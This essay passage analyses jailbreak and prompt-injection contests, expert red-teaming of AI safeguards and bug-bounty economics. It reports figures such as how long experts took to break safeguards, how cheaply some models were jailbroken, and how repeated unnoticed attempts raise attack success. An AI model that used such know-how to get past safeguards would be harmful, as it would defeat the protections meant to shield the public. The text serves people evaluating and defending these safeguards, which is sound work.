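The middle row uses Gray Swan's November 2026 figure for chemical misuse of GPT-6.2 Astra. The bottom row uses the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the injection contest. A safeguard that stops 98.6% of attempts helps against someone who tries once or twice, but not against someone who can keep trying without being noticed.

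Real attempts aren't independent. Entrants broke Opus on only 13 of 37 targets. Suppose all the successes behind its 0.5% average success rate came from those 13, with attempts spread evenly over all the targets. An attacker who picked a target at random and tried 100 times would then succeed about 27% of the time, rather than the 39% expected if attempts were independent, because many attackers would pick one of the 24 targets where nothing works. Someone who knew which targets were weak would succeed 76% of the time.

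Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances, but a developer that watches for repeated attempts can ban them before their hundredth try. Anthropic monitors Fable 5 for this purpose, and began keeping customer data for 30 days to do so. The number of attempts an attacker can make before someone notices may matter as much as the success rate, but a contest that never bans anyone doesn't measure that number.

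### What hired experts find

A developer can also have paid specialists or a government institute test its safeguards, and measure how long they take to break them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this with most of the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

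A fortyfold increase is real progress, but the exact multiple is unreliable if each figure comes from a single effort. Under the constant-rate assumption, two equally strong safeguards would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 2% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true ratio could easily be 10 or 100.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) called time to break "a pretty rough metric." It depends heavily on what the model is asked. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Times also varied across recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. These times exclude the years the testers spent developing their skills, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

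UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, while 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on Anthropic's prototype without finding one. Participants in the public demo found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, so an expert who needs seven hours is working about 500 times as fast. The systems and scoring differed, so nobody should take that ratio literally, but skill clearly matters a great deal. A few days with a good team may reveal more about how a safeguard would hold up against a determined attacker than a month of public testing.

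The experts get further partly because they have better access and can build on what they learned from earlier models. But there are few of them, and they can develop habits. A contest brings in people with other ideas, so a developer has a good reason to use both. If the experts break a safeguard and the crowd doesn't, the developer should believe the experts, because a working jailbreak shows that the safeguard can be broken even if everyone else failed.

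The nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It built a tool that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and ran the same attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of an attack that worked in every field at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tool found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

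That last figure is like the upper bound for an unwon contest, but in dollars. FAR.AI warned that it was "not a certificate of safety," and that its headline prices assumed the attacker put in little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

The warning was sensible, because anyone who saw only FAR.AI's result could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had never had a universal jailbreak. Forkast reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks that let the model carry out long tasks in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI made fixes after the institute's reports, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version.

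Running a fixed set of attacks on successive models is a cheaper way to get evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks that new models resist jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. These tests are good evidence that the newer model better resists attacks OpenAI already has, but the most important attack may be one that nobody has tried yet.

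### What a developer can fairly claim

If nobody wins a challenge, the developer can fairly say that a particular group of people, with particular knowledge and a given number of hours, failed to get a specific result from one version of its system. It can also report the upper bound if it states the bound's assumptions. It can't fairly say that the system is secure, or that the contest confirmed that the unbroken parts work. HackerOne came close to the second claim when it wrote that the findings of Anthropic's demo had validated where the guardrails remained effective.

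Anthropic was more careful about Fable 5. It said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak and that someone probably would eventually, which is about as much as the testing could support. In the same statement, Anthropic made the much larger claim that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. Readers can't judge that claim without knowing how similar testers did against the older models, and the statement included no such figures.

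A won challenge shows that a safeguard can be broken, but not that it is useless, because a safeguard that takes a skilled person weeks to break still stops most people. How much a win matters also depends on what the winner got the model to do. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* the company argued that the jailbreaks reported so far had only unlocked requests within this margin. Outsiders can't check such an argument if all they know is that someone won.

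A severity rating would help if it included a date. Anthropic explains its draft severity scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could have found the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

Developers could publish most of what outsiders need to interpret a result without revealing any jailbreaks. The most useful details are the number of active entrants, their experience and their total hours, with an explanation of how the developer estimated them. A count of distinct techniques would show how much of that effort was repetition. Readers also need to know what entrants could see, whether the system changed during the test and whether it was the version that customers use. Developers should also report how often the system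 refused harmless requests alongside the result.

Partial successes also matter, as do the results of any expert testing on the same version. If hired testers broke a safeguard that the public couldn't, a company that announces only the public result is misleading people.

Finally, a developer should describe the close calls and say who decided them. After its demo, for example, Anthropic explained why it considered one of the four winning entries borderline. Readers who disagree can count that entry as a second universal jailbreak and redo the calculation.

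## Do bounties find flaws before attackers do?

A bounty protects people only if it finds flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, and finds them first. A company can count the reports it receives, but it rarely learns which of those flaws an attacker was about to find. The best evidence comes from ordinary software, where companies have offered bounties for three decades. It shows fairly clearly that higher rewards bring in more of the most serious flaws, but there is much less evidence on whether attackers would have found the same ones.

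### A race for the same flaw

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, treat a bounty as a race. A software company first chooses when to release its product and how much to pay for a severe flaw. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. If a researcher finds the flaw first, they collect the bounty and gain some reputation. If an attacker does, the attacker profits from exploiting it and the company suffers the damage. (The full model also includes less skilled researchers who look for minor flaws.)

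| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n, m | Number of researchers and number of attackers | 2 and 2 |
| K | Chance that a severe flaw remains at release | 50% |
| p | Bounty | 0, then 8 |
| r | Value of the reputation a researcher gains | 2 |
| W | What an attacker gains from the flaw | 10 |
| c, b | How costly searching is for researchers and for attackers | 2 and 2 |
| L | What the company loses if an attacker is first | 32 |

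People search harder when the reward is large compared with the cost of searching. The researchers' advantage over the attackers is therefore

D = (r + p)/c − W/b

If there is a flaw to find, the chance that a particular researcher finds it first is

1/(n + m) × [1 + mKD / ((n + m)(n + m − 1))]

and the chance that a particular attacker does is

1/(n + m) × [1 − nKD / ((n + m)(n + m − 1))]

When D is zero, everyone has the same chance. The model's first main result is that a higher bounty raises D, which increases every researcher's chance and reduces every attacker's.

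Amounts of money in the example are in arbitrary units. Without a bounty, D is 2/2 − 10/2, or −4. Each researcher has a one-in-six chance of being first and each attacker a one-in-three chance, so the attackers win two races out of three. The most profitable bounty for this company is 8. With that bounty, a researcher stands to gain as much as an attacker, so D is zero and each side wins half the time.

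The second result is that a company whose most profitable bounty is above zero does better with a program than without one. This is nearly true by construction, since a company that is free to offer nothing will offer a bounty only if doing so is profitable. In the example, the company's expected breach losses fall from 10.7 to 8, but it expects to pay 2 in bounties, so its total cost falls by only about 6%. If running the program costs more than 0.67, the company is better off without it. Gal-Or and colleagues accept that such fixed costs can make it rational to have no bounty.

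The example leaves out one benefit that the full model includes. Without a program, a researcher may publish a flaw before the company has fixed it, and a bounty lets the company require the researcher to keep the flaw secret until then.

The model also implies that a company with a bounty releases its software earlier, when more flaws remain. Gal-Or and colleagues warn against treating this as a general prediction, because it depends on the company being able to check reports and ship fixes quickly.

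By one calculation, a company running an invite-only program should let in about five experts if it expects ten attackers, and about 50 if it expects 100. Each extra entrant reduces everyone else's chance of winning, so they all search less. This is a reason besides secrecy to limit invitations, but the calculation assumes that all the experts are equally good. The AI contests have depended on a few exceptional people whom nobody could have identified beforehand, which is a reason to invite more.

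### Do researchers and attackers look in the same places?

Finding flaws before attackers do matters only if attackers would have found the same flaws. If rediscovery (two parties independently finding the same flaw) is rare, a company may spend its money fixing flaws that no attacker would have found.

The best-known figures come from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for zero-days (flaws with no public fix). The collection covered 14 years, and they checked how often somebody else had found and disclosed the same flaws. The median overlap was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, and the overlap was 40% over the full 14 years.

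Ablon and Bogart suggest that the short-term rates are low partly because people who build exploits in private may look for different kinds of flaws, and use different techniques, than people who publish their findings. For example, automated testing often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

More worryingly, about a quarter of the exploits in the same data lasted no more than 18 months before their flaws became public. The overlap can still be under 6% a year because a stockpile contains many old flaws that have already survived their riskiest period. When flaws were rediscovered, it was often within the first year.

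The difference greatly affects how much a fix is worth. Suppose a flaw would cost a company $1 million if an attacker found it. If the chance of that is 5.76% within a year, fixing the flaw now saves an expected $58,000 or so over the year. If the chance is 25% within 18 months, the fix saves an expected $250,000 over that period. Either amount would justify a decent bounty, up to a limit.

RAND's figures are also only a proxy for the risk from attackers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose) points out that RAND measured how often flaws become public. Critics of government stockpiles worry more about an adversary finding the same flaw and keeping it secret. The rate at which that happens could be higher or lower than RAND's.

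Web browsers provide a much larger sample. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 25,000 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, and about 6,000 for Firefox. A second person reported the same flaw in 4% to 12% of cases, depending on the browser and the type of release. Average fix times ranged from 12 to 103 days, so these rediscovery rates are far above RAND's for a similar period. This is probably because large crowds were searching the same two products for rewards, whereas RAND's collection came from a small group of specialists.

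Atefi and colleagues also compared the kinds of flaw found by outside researchers, companies' own security teams and attackers, and saw significant differences. So bounties find flaws that internal teams miss, but researchers don't concentrate on the flaws that attackers exploit. Atefi and colleagues recommend paying researchers more to look for those. However, part of the difference between researchers and attackers may arise because bounties work. If researchers find a certain kind of flaw quickly, the company fixes it before attackers can exploit it.

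The jailbreak contests described earlier do not provide a comparable rate of rediscovery. They tested whether an attack that beats one model also beats others, not whether two people will think of the same attack. Rediscovery is also harder to define for jailbreaks, because a software flaw is in a particular piece of code, whereas two jailbreaks can use the same trick in completely different words.

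In Gray Swan's prompt injection contest, four of the five families of widely effective attacks each had a single author, so the best attacks may be hard for others to find independently. But the researchers grouped attacks by similar wording, so they could have missed two people using the same idea in different words.

AI developers are better placed than software companies to measure whether bounties find flaws before attackers do. When an entrant reports a jailbreak, the developer can search its records for customers who used the same trick earlier, whereas a browser company cannot normally see what attackers do on other people's computers. The search would reach back only as far as the developer keeps its records (30 days for Claude Fable 5) and would miss jailbreaks that look different from the reported one.

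### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

Gal-Or and colleagues assume that researchers search harder when the bounty rises. Google provided a good test of this assumption in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards for the lowest of the four tiers unchanged. Rewards there had barely changed since 2013.

Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, used the company's records from January 2023 to December 2024. They counted 957 flaws from 487 researchers after removing duplicates and reports that led to no confirmed flaw. For comparison, they examined 367 flaws from two other Google bounties that had not changed their rewards. They stopped at the end of 2024 because AI tools spread quickly the following year and other companies, including OpenAI, raised their own rewards.

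The number of flaws rose 37%, from about 35 a month to 48, compared with 11% in the comparison programs. The table also gives the elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws.

| Type of flaw | Extra flaws per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
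|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Rated high severity or worse | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier (systems where a flaw has global impact) | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The response in the top tier was large, but the elasticity estimate of 7.24 is very imprecise. Top-tier flaws made up only about 1% of the total before the change and about 7% afterward, so a few more or fewer reports could have altered the estimate a great deal. Its interval still excludes a weak response. The interval for reports of exceptional quality runs from well below 1 to above 5, so it doesn't rule out a weak response.

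Wang and colleagues conclude that reports of the most valuable flaws responded most strongly, which holds when value means the tier of the system under attack. Reports of flaws with a high severity rating, which describes the attack itself, responded about as weakly as reports in general. Google may therefore mainly have persuaded people to examine its most important systems. Part of the gain came from people shifting effort between tiers, since the share of flaws in the second-lowest tier fell by half.

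The evidence that higher rewards caused the increase is also stronger for top-tier flaws than for all flaws together. When the researchers tested for a jump when rewards rose, they found one for top-tier flaws but could not rule out chance for the total. They then excluded Google's cloud products, which had accounted for roughly 40% of flaws in the main program and got a separate bounty in October 2024. The overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier flaws and exceptional reports remained.

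Google appears to have got good value. Its monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 before the change to $202,000 after it, estimated by multiplying the monthly number of flaws by the average reward. The increase works out at about $11,500 for each additional flaw, including the three a month in the top tier. However, Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway, and the study does not show how many its own engineers would have found.

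The extra work came from researchers who had already taken part and from a small group of newcomers. The returning researchers found more top-tier flaws and wrote more exceptional reports, which suggests that they could have done so earlier but had not found it worth the effort. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few were unusually productive, and the most productive of them had not come from Google's other bounties. Wang and colleagues think that professionals respond to higher pay, while people who stumble on a flaw while using a product mostly do not.

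*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng analyzed more than 3,800 monthly observations of programs on HackerOne. Larger bounties typically drew only slightly more reports, which Sridhar and Ng took to mean that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Google's elasticity for all flaws was also low, at 0.21. Sridhar and Ng looked at the typical response across many programs, which could easily hide a few experts responding strongly to very large rewards. Both studies use data from before AI changed the work, so neither shows how researchers respond to rewards now.

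### What AI-written reports did to bounties

AI tools have made it easy to produce a report that looks like an expert wrote it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Oyama and colleagues. One maintainer had pointed out months earlier that even cutting the reward would discourage some highly skilled researchers.

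The triage time per useful flaw rises quickly as the share of valid reports falls. In Hack the Pentagon, about one report in eight described a new and valid flaw. If each report takes an hour to check, that is eight hours per useful flaw. At one in 50, it would be 50 hours, even if researchers found the same number of flaws.

Valid reports can also overwhelm a company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the cost of suspecting a flaw from the costs of confirming it, showing that it matters, preparing a fix and releasing it. AI has made the first step very cheap, but people still have to review the fixes. The paper cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found 271 of the bugs fixed in one version of Firefox. A company that can find flaws on this scale has less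 reason to pay outsiders for easy ones, and may already have more flaws than its engineers can fix.

Bounty platforms and the companies that use them have responded by making it harder to submit reports. Bugcrowd, which reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks, announced permanent bans for people who submit many low-effort reports. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of the flaw, and the software project Node.js turns away researchers with no track record on HackerOne.

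Such rules can also block good reports. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not proved that the keys could be exploited, which would have required carrying out an attack.

Pesoli and colleagues report that Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and later revised its Android and Chrome rewards to focus on high-value categories of flaw. In October 2026 it suspended its open-source bounty because of AI submissions. Google seems willing to pay a lot for rare, serious flaws, but not to read unlimited reports to find them.

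### When rules against spam help attackers

Oyama and colleagues added the new rules to the race model. In their version, researchers must spend or risk something to take part, such as the time to write a demonstration or a deposit. A researcher joins only if the expected winnings make up for this. The company pays for triage in proportion to the researchers' total search effort. Attackers never submit reports, so the rules don't require them to spend or risk anything.

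Stricter rules therefore both hurt and help the company. Some researchers leave, so attackers face less competition and find more flaws first. But the company also receives fewer reports and spends less on triage and bounties.

In the main example there are ten attackers, a breach costs the company 30, and the bounty stays fixed at about 20. Stricter rules cut the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8 (the model allows fractions of a person). Those who remain have fewer rivals and each work about 17% harder, but the researchers' total effort falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68. The table shows how the company's total cost changes.

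| Triage cost per unit of search effort | Total cost before | Total cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

In the first row, the rules cost the company 1.18 before any savings on triage, because the extra breach damage exceeds the savings on bounties. The rules also remove 5.57 units of search effort, so they help the company only if triage costs more than about 0.21 per unit of effort (1.18 divided by 5.57).

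Oyama and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers for comparison with the earlier model's examples, and a company could not look up its own triage cost in these units. They found a threshold with all 14 sets of values they tried, so its existence is more credible than its exact level. The threshold was higher for companies with more to lose, rising from 0.12 when a breach cost 10 to 0.85 when it cost 100. At a breach cost of 100, the stricter rules drove away every researcher.

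The result also depends on the company leaving its bounty unchanged. If it adjusts the bounty whenever the rules change, stricter rules never help it in the main example, because it could reduce reports more cheaply by lowering the bounty.

A platform might not notice the harm. In the example, each remaining researcher's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. The platform would see researchers succeeding more often and might conclude that its rules were working, even though its customer was suffering more breaches.

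Oyama and colleagues offer companies a cautious test of whether the rules have helped. They definitely have if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. A company that would lose $1 million in a breach and now receives two fewer such reports would need to save more than $2 million. Few companies will save that much, but saving less doesn't show that the rules failed, because attackers may never have found those two flaws.

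The model's biggest omission is spam. It assumes that every report comes from an expert who is searching in earnest, so it leaves out the benefit of rules that stop worthless reports. It can show how deterring good researchers might backfire, but not whether the actual rules were a mistake. The curl maintainers were dealing with a flood of worthless reports, and strict rules might have served them well. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this, and they favor filters that remove worthless reports without discouraging anyone else, if anyone can make them accurate enough.

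The model also carries over the assumption that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers helps attackers less than the table suggests.

### What applies to AI safeguards

The argument about hurdles to participation applies fairly directly to safeguard bounties. OpenAI's application process and secrecy terms burden researchers, while an attacker can often just open an account. An invite-only program also receives few reports, so extra hurdles save little triage work. Oyama and colleagues' reasoning implies that hurdles are most likely to do harm in this situation. But screening entrants is also meant to keep working jailbreaks away from people who might misuse them, a purpose that neither model includes.

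In the race model too, a company that forbids entrants to talk about their findings should expect to pay more for the same effort, because reputation partly substitutes for cash. If researchers lose one dollar's worth of reputation, the most profitable bounty rises by 50 cents.

Google's experience suggests that a much larger top prize might attract a few very capable people to a jailbreak bounty, which would help if the pool of skilled contestants is shrinking, as Gray Swan's chief executive believes. But Google pays for each qualifying flaw, so a researcher can expect a fairly steady income, unlike someone pursuing OpenAI's top biology reward. The elasticities from Google's software bounty therefore may not apply to such a risky prize.

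Gal-Or and colleagues assume that the race to find a flaw ends once somebody finds it. A researcher's report leads to a fix, and an attack usually alerts the company, which then fixes the flaw. This assumption fits safeguards less well, because many people can use the same jailbreak without the developer noticing, and a fix may stop one version while close variants still work.

How much a fix helps then depends on how many other jailbreaks remain. Suppose a safeguard has 20 different jailbreaks, and an attacker would need an average of 1,000 hours to find any particular one. On average, the attacker finds the first of them after 50 hours. Fixing one jailbreak raises that average only to about 53 hours, while a single fix that stops ten raises it to 100. A bounty that produces a long list of separate patches may therefore do little to slow attackers down, even if researchers find each of the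 patched flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's exchange classifier was a more promising response because it addressed a weakness that many attacks could share.

The race model also counts only the company's own losses. This simplification is reasonable for a software company, which pays for its breaches through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. But if a jailbreak helped someone make a biological weapon, nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. In the model, the most profitable bounty rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the company expects to lose in a breach, but harm to anyone else adds nothing. A developer that sets its rewards this way will pay too little for the jailbreaks that are most dangerous to the public.

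## Does a public invitation attract more attackers or help them?

Even a well-priced bounty can do harm. The publicity may draw attackers who would otherwise have ignored the system. Attackers who were already interested may learn from the contest, and many honest attempts may hide a real attack. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from ordinary software, and much of it is weak.

### Oracle's "Unbreakable" campaign

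In November 2001 the database company Oracle began advertising its software as "Unbreakable." Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, said even people inside the company feared the slogan would provoke hackers, according to CRN's *Oracle Unbreakable*.

Seven weeks later, Oracle's marketing chief, Mark Jarvis, said weekly attacks on its website had risen from about 3,000 to 30,000. "We are not inviting hackers," he added in The Irish Times' *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*, though CRN reported that Ellison had challenged developers to break in.

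The tenfold rise is weaker evidence than it seems that the campaign attracted attackers. Jarvis was promoting the campaign, and the attacks helped the sales pitch because Oracle said that none had succeeded. Two years later, in *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*, the company's security chief, Mary Ann Davidson, described the increase to Chapman as a rise in port scans, from 2,000 a week to 30,000. A port scan checks which services on a computer respond to outsiders. It may come before an attack, but it isn't a break-in.

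Jarvis also said the attackers were looking for flaws in Windows NT, although Oracle ran its site on Unix. Anyone who had studied the site would have known that, so much of the extra traffic probably came from novices or automated tools. Neither executive said how many people were responsible, and one person with a script can send thousands of scans.

David Litchfield, a British security researcher, found the serious flaws, at least seven of them by January 2002. He discovered them while building a security scanner for Oracle products, and one had been in the database since at least 1999, according to The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002). CRN reported that Oracle had learned of one flaw in the summer of 2001, months before the campaign, so the slogan can't have prompted that discovery.

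In *Black Hat 2012* (2012), Litchfield recalled that he and his brother had found 36 flaws within 24 hours of Ellison's announcement. This fits poorly with the reports from 2002. Litchfield said then that the slogan didn't bother him, and *Multiple Security Flaws Found in Oracle Servers* (Olavsrud, 2002) reported that a US computer emergency center warned in March of that year of nearly 20 flaws he had found. The earlier accounts deserve more weight, though the boast may have encouraged him to keep looking.

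Oracle's "Unbreakable" slogan made the flaws bigger news. Litchfield opened a paper on them with the statement that "Oracle9i is breakable," according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Flaws Found in Oracle DB, App Server* (2002). Davidson argued that the campaign improved security by forcing Oracle to live up to it. That may be true, but Oracle could have looked for flaws just as hard without the advertisements.

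### The Bitfi wallet

The dare played a larger part with Bitfi, a $120 device for storing cryptocurrency. Reisinger (2018) reported in *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet* that in July 2018 the device's promoter, the antivirus pioneer John McAfee, called it the world's first unhackable device and announced a $100,000 bounty for anyone who could hack it. Within days Bitfi was offering $250,000.

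To win, an entrant had to take coins from a Bitfi device without knowing its passphrase. But the device did not store the key that controlled the coins, so the contest tested the one kind of theft the design handled well. In its terms, quoted by the security blog rya.nc, Bitfi said the program was "not intended to help Bitfi to identify security vulnerabilities" because the company already considered its security absolute.

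Researchers ignored the bounty's rules and examined the whole Bitfi wallet. Within a week of the launch, they showed that someone with access to a device could tamper with it and return it without the owner noticing, according to The Register's *'Unhackable' Bitfi crypto-currency wallet maker will be shocked to find fingernails exist* (2018). The bounty excluded that attack. Bitfi later hired a security manager, closed the bounty and dropped the word "unhackable," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts ‘Unhackable’ Claims*.

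Bitfi's dare seems to have caused some of the attacks on its wallet. One researcher, who had earlier worked on cracking similar schemes, looked at the wallet after hearing about McAfee's advertising, according to a post on rya.nc. But Bitfi made its boast at the launch, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and a new wallet might have attracted researchers anyway.

Most of the people who responded were critics who published their findings. This hurt Bitfi but helped its customers, who learned about weaknesses that had been there from the start. Neither the Bitfi nor the Oracle case shows that a public challenge attracts capable criminals, which is the more serious worry about inviting attacks.

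Organizers can reduce this risk by controlling what they expose. For example, breaking Anthropic's public demo or one of Gray Swan's simulated agents doesn't give anyone access to customer files. An invite-only bounty attracts less attention than a public one. Organizers can also avoid boasting, which brings publicity without helping researchers.

### What happens after a flaw becomes public

Two studies measured how attacks change when information about a flaw becomes public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, used 14 honeypots, which are computers set up only to record attacks. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen software flaws during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They classed each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch,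 or patched, and compared attack rates as flaws changed status.

In a simple comparison, the researchers found that publishing a flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day, but that figure appears to rest on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the researchers entered the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign cuts the average to about 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Their regression, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives an increase of 0.11.

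Both estimates depend on few cases, since attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. Some of those attacks came before anyone had published the flaw, so secrecy did not prevent every attacker from learning about it.

The researchers also found signs that attackers learn from patches. When a flaw became public together with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues think attackers studied the patches to work out how to exploit the flaws, then attacked users who had not installed the patches. An AI developer has an advantage here because it can update a hosted model for everyone at once.

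The second, much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. It compared full disclosure, in which a researcher tells everyone about a flaw at once, with limited disclosure, in which the software company hears first.

Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers wrote that attacks also ended sooner, which suggests defenders reacted faster too. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

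These studies provide little evidence about whether invitations attract attackers, because they concern the release of information about particular flaws. An invitation may reveal only that a system exists and that its owner wants it tested. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that honeypots can't show attacks aimed at a particular organization, which are the kind an invitation would attract. The results are more relevant to what might happen if a contest entrant leaked a working attack.

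### When does secrecy help?

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He uses these questions to reconcile two slogans that give opposite advice about disclosure: "there is no security through obscurity," from programmers, and "loose lips sink ships," from the military.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
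|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already widely known | Open source: outside experts can improve the system |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: secrecy is best | Information sharing: defenders should tell one another, but carefully |

A working universal jailbreak helps attackers a lot. The military approach makes sense if only one developer's model has the weakness, because that developer can fix it without telling the public. If other companies' models share the weakness, those companies need the information too, which makes the case for careful sharing much stronger.

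Swire also explains that secrecy becomes less useful as attackers make more attempts, learn more from each one and share more of what they learn. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but it is much less useful once survivors have told others where it is. Swire rates these factors only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so the model can't measure how much harm an invitation would do.

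All three factors are high for a classifier in a public chatbot. An attacker can send many messages cheaply, see whether the system blocks them, and post the results online. Keeping the classifier's design secret slows attackers but can't stop them. A contest on the same classifier may teach attackers little that they couldn't learn from the product, so the case for inviting outsiders is fairly strong.

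A contest can still make it easier to learn how to attack a safeguard. Entrants in Anthropic's demo had a fixed target and an automated grader, while customers have neither and risk a ban if they keep trying. Someone could practice in a contest and then use the same approach on the product. Organizers can limit this by keeping successful attacks private until they have improved the safeguard, or by giving less feedback, though less feedback also makes a contest less informative.

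How much attackers can reuse depends partly on how specialized the attacks are. Bazinska and colleagues found that attacks written for one simulated application were much less effective in another. They withheld their strongest attacks and argued that the benefits of releasing the rest substantially outweighed the risks. That judgment is reasonable, but they did not track how anyone used the data. A person may also learn a general technique from an attack that fails when copied word for word.

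Swire's factors favor secrecy when a system is hidden, such as an internal server that few outsiders know about. Attackers make few attempts, risk being caught each time, and learn little if they see only a refused connection. Announcing a contest on the server would give up much of that protection by telling attackers where to look and letting them try repeatedly. The owner would do better to hire a few testers and keep the work quiet.

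In a reply to Swire, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) argued that people notice when somebody steals a chair but may not know when somebody has hacked them. An intruder can learn a great deal from attacking a hidden system while the owner learns nothing. Secrecy is therefore risky if the owner treats an absence of alarms as evidence that nobody has got in.

A developer can also open one layer to testing and keep another hidden. Secrecy protects a system that quietly flags accounts for later review better than it protects a classifier that blocks answers. Users can see when the classifier blocks an answer, but an attacker who receives a ban days later may not know which message caused it.

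### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies meant to control digital music. Four were watermarks, inaudible signals hidden in a recording. Entrants had about three weeks to make a watermark undetectable without spoiling the song, and an automated checker showed whether they had succeeded.

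A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton University beat all four watermarks according to the checker, though people still disagreed about whether the altered songs sounded good enough. Craver, McGregor and colleagues point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that the team had less information than a real pirate would have had. SDMI had offered a small payment to successful entrants who signed a confidentiality agreement, but the team turned it down to keep its right to publish.

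SDMI tried to stop publication anyway. On April 9, 2001, shortly before the team was due to present its paper at a conference, SDMI's lawyer Matthew Oppenheim wrote to Felten, arguing that publishing would go beyond what entrants had agreed to when they downloaded the music. He warned of action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against getting around copy protection. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes the letter.

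The researchers withdrew the paper, but somebody leaked the letter, and at least one website posted both the letter and the full paper, which made the methods public. The dispute probably brought the methods more readers than a specialist conference would have.

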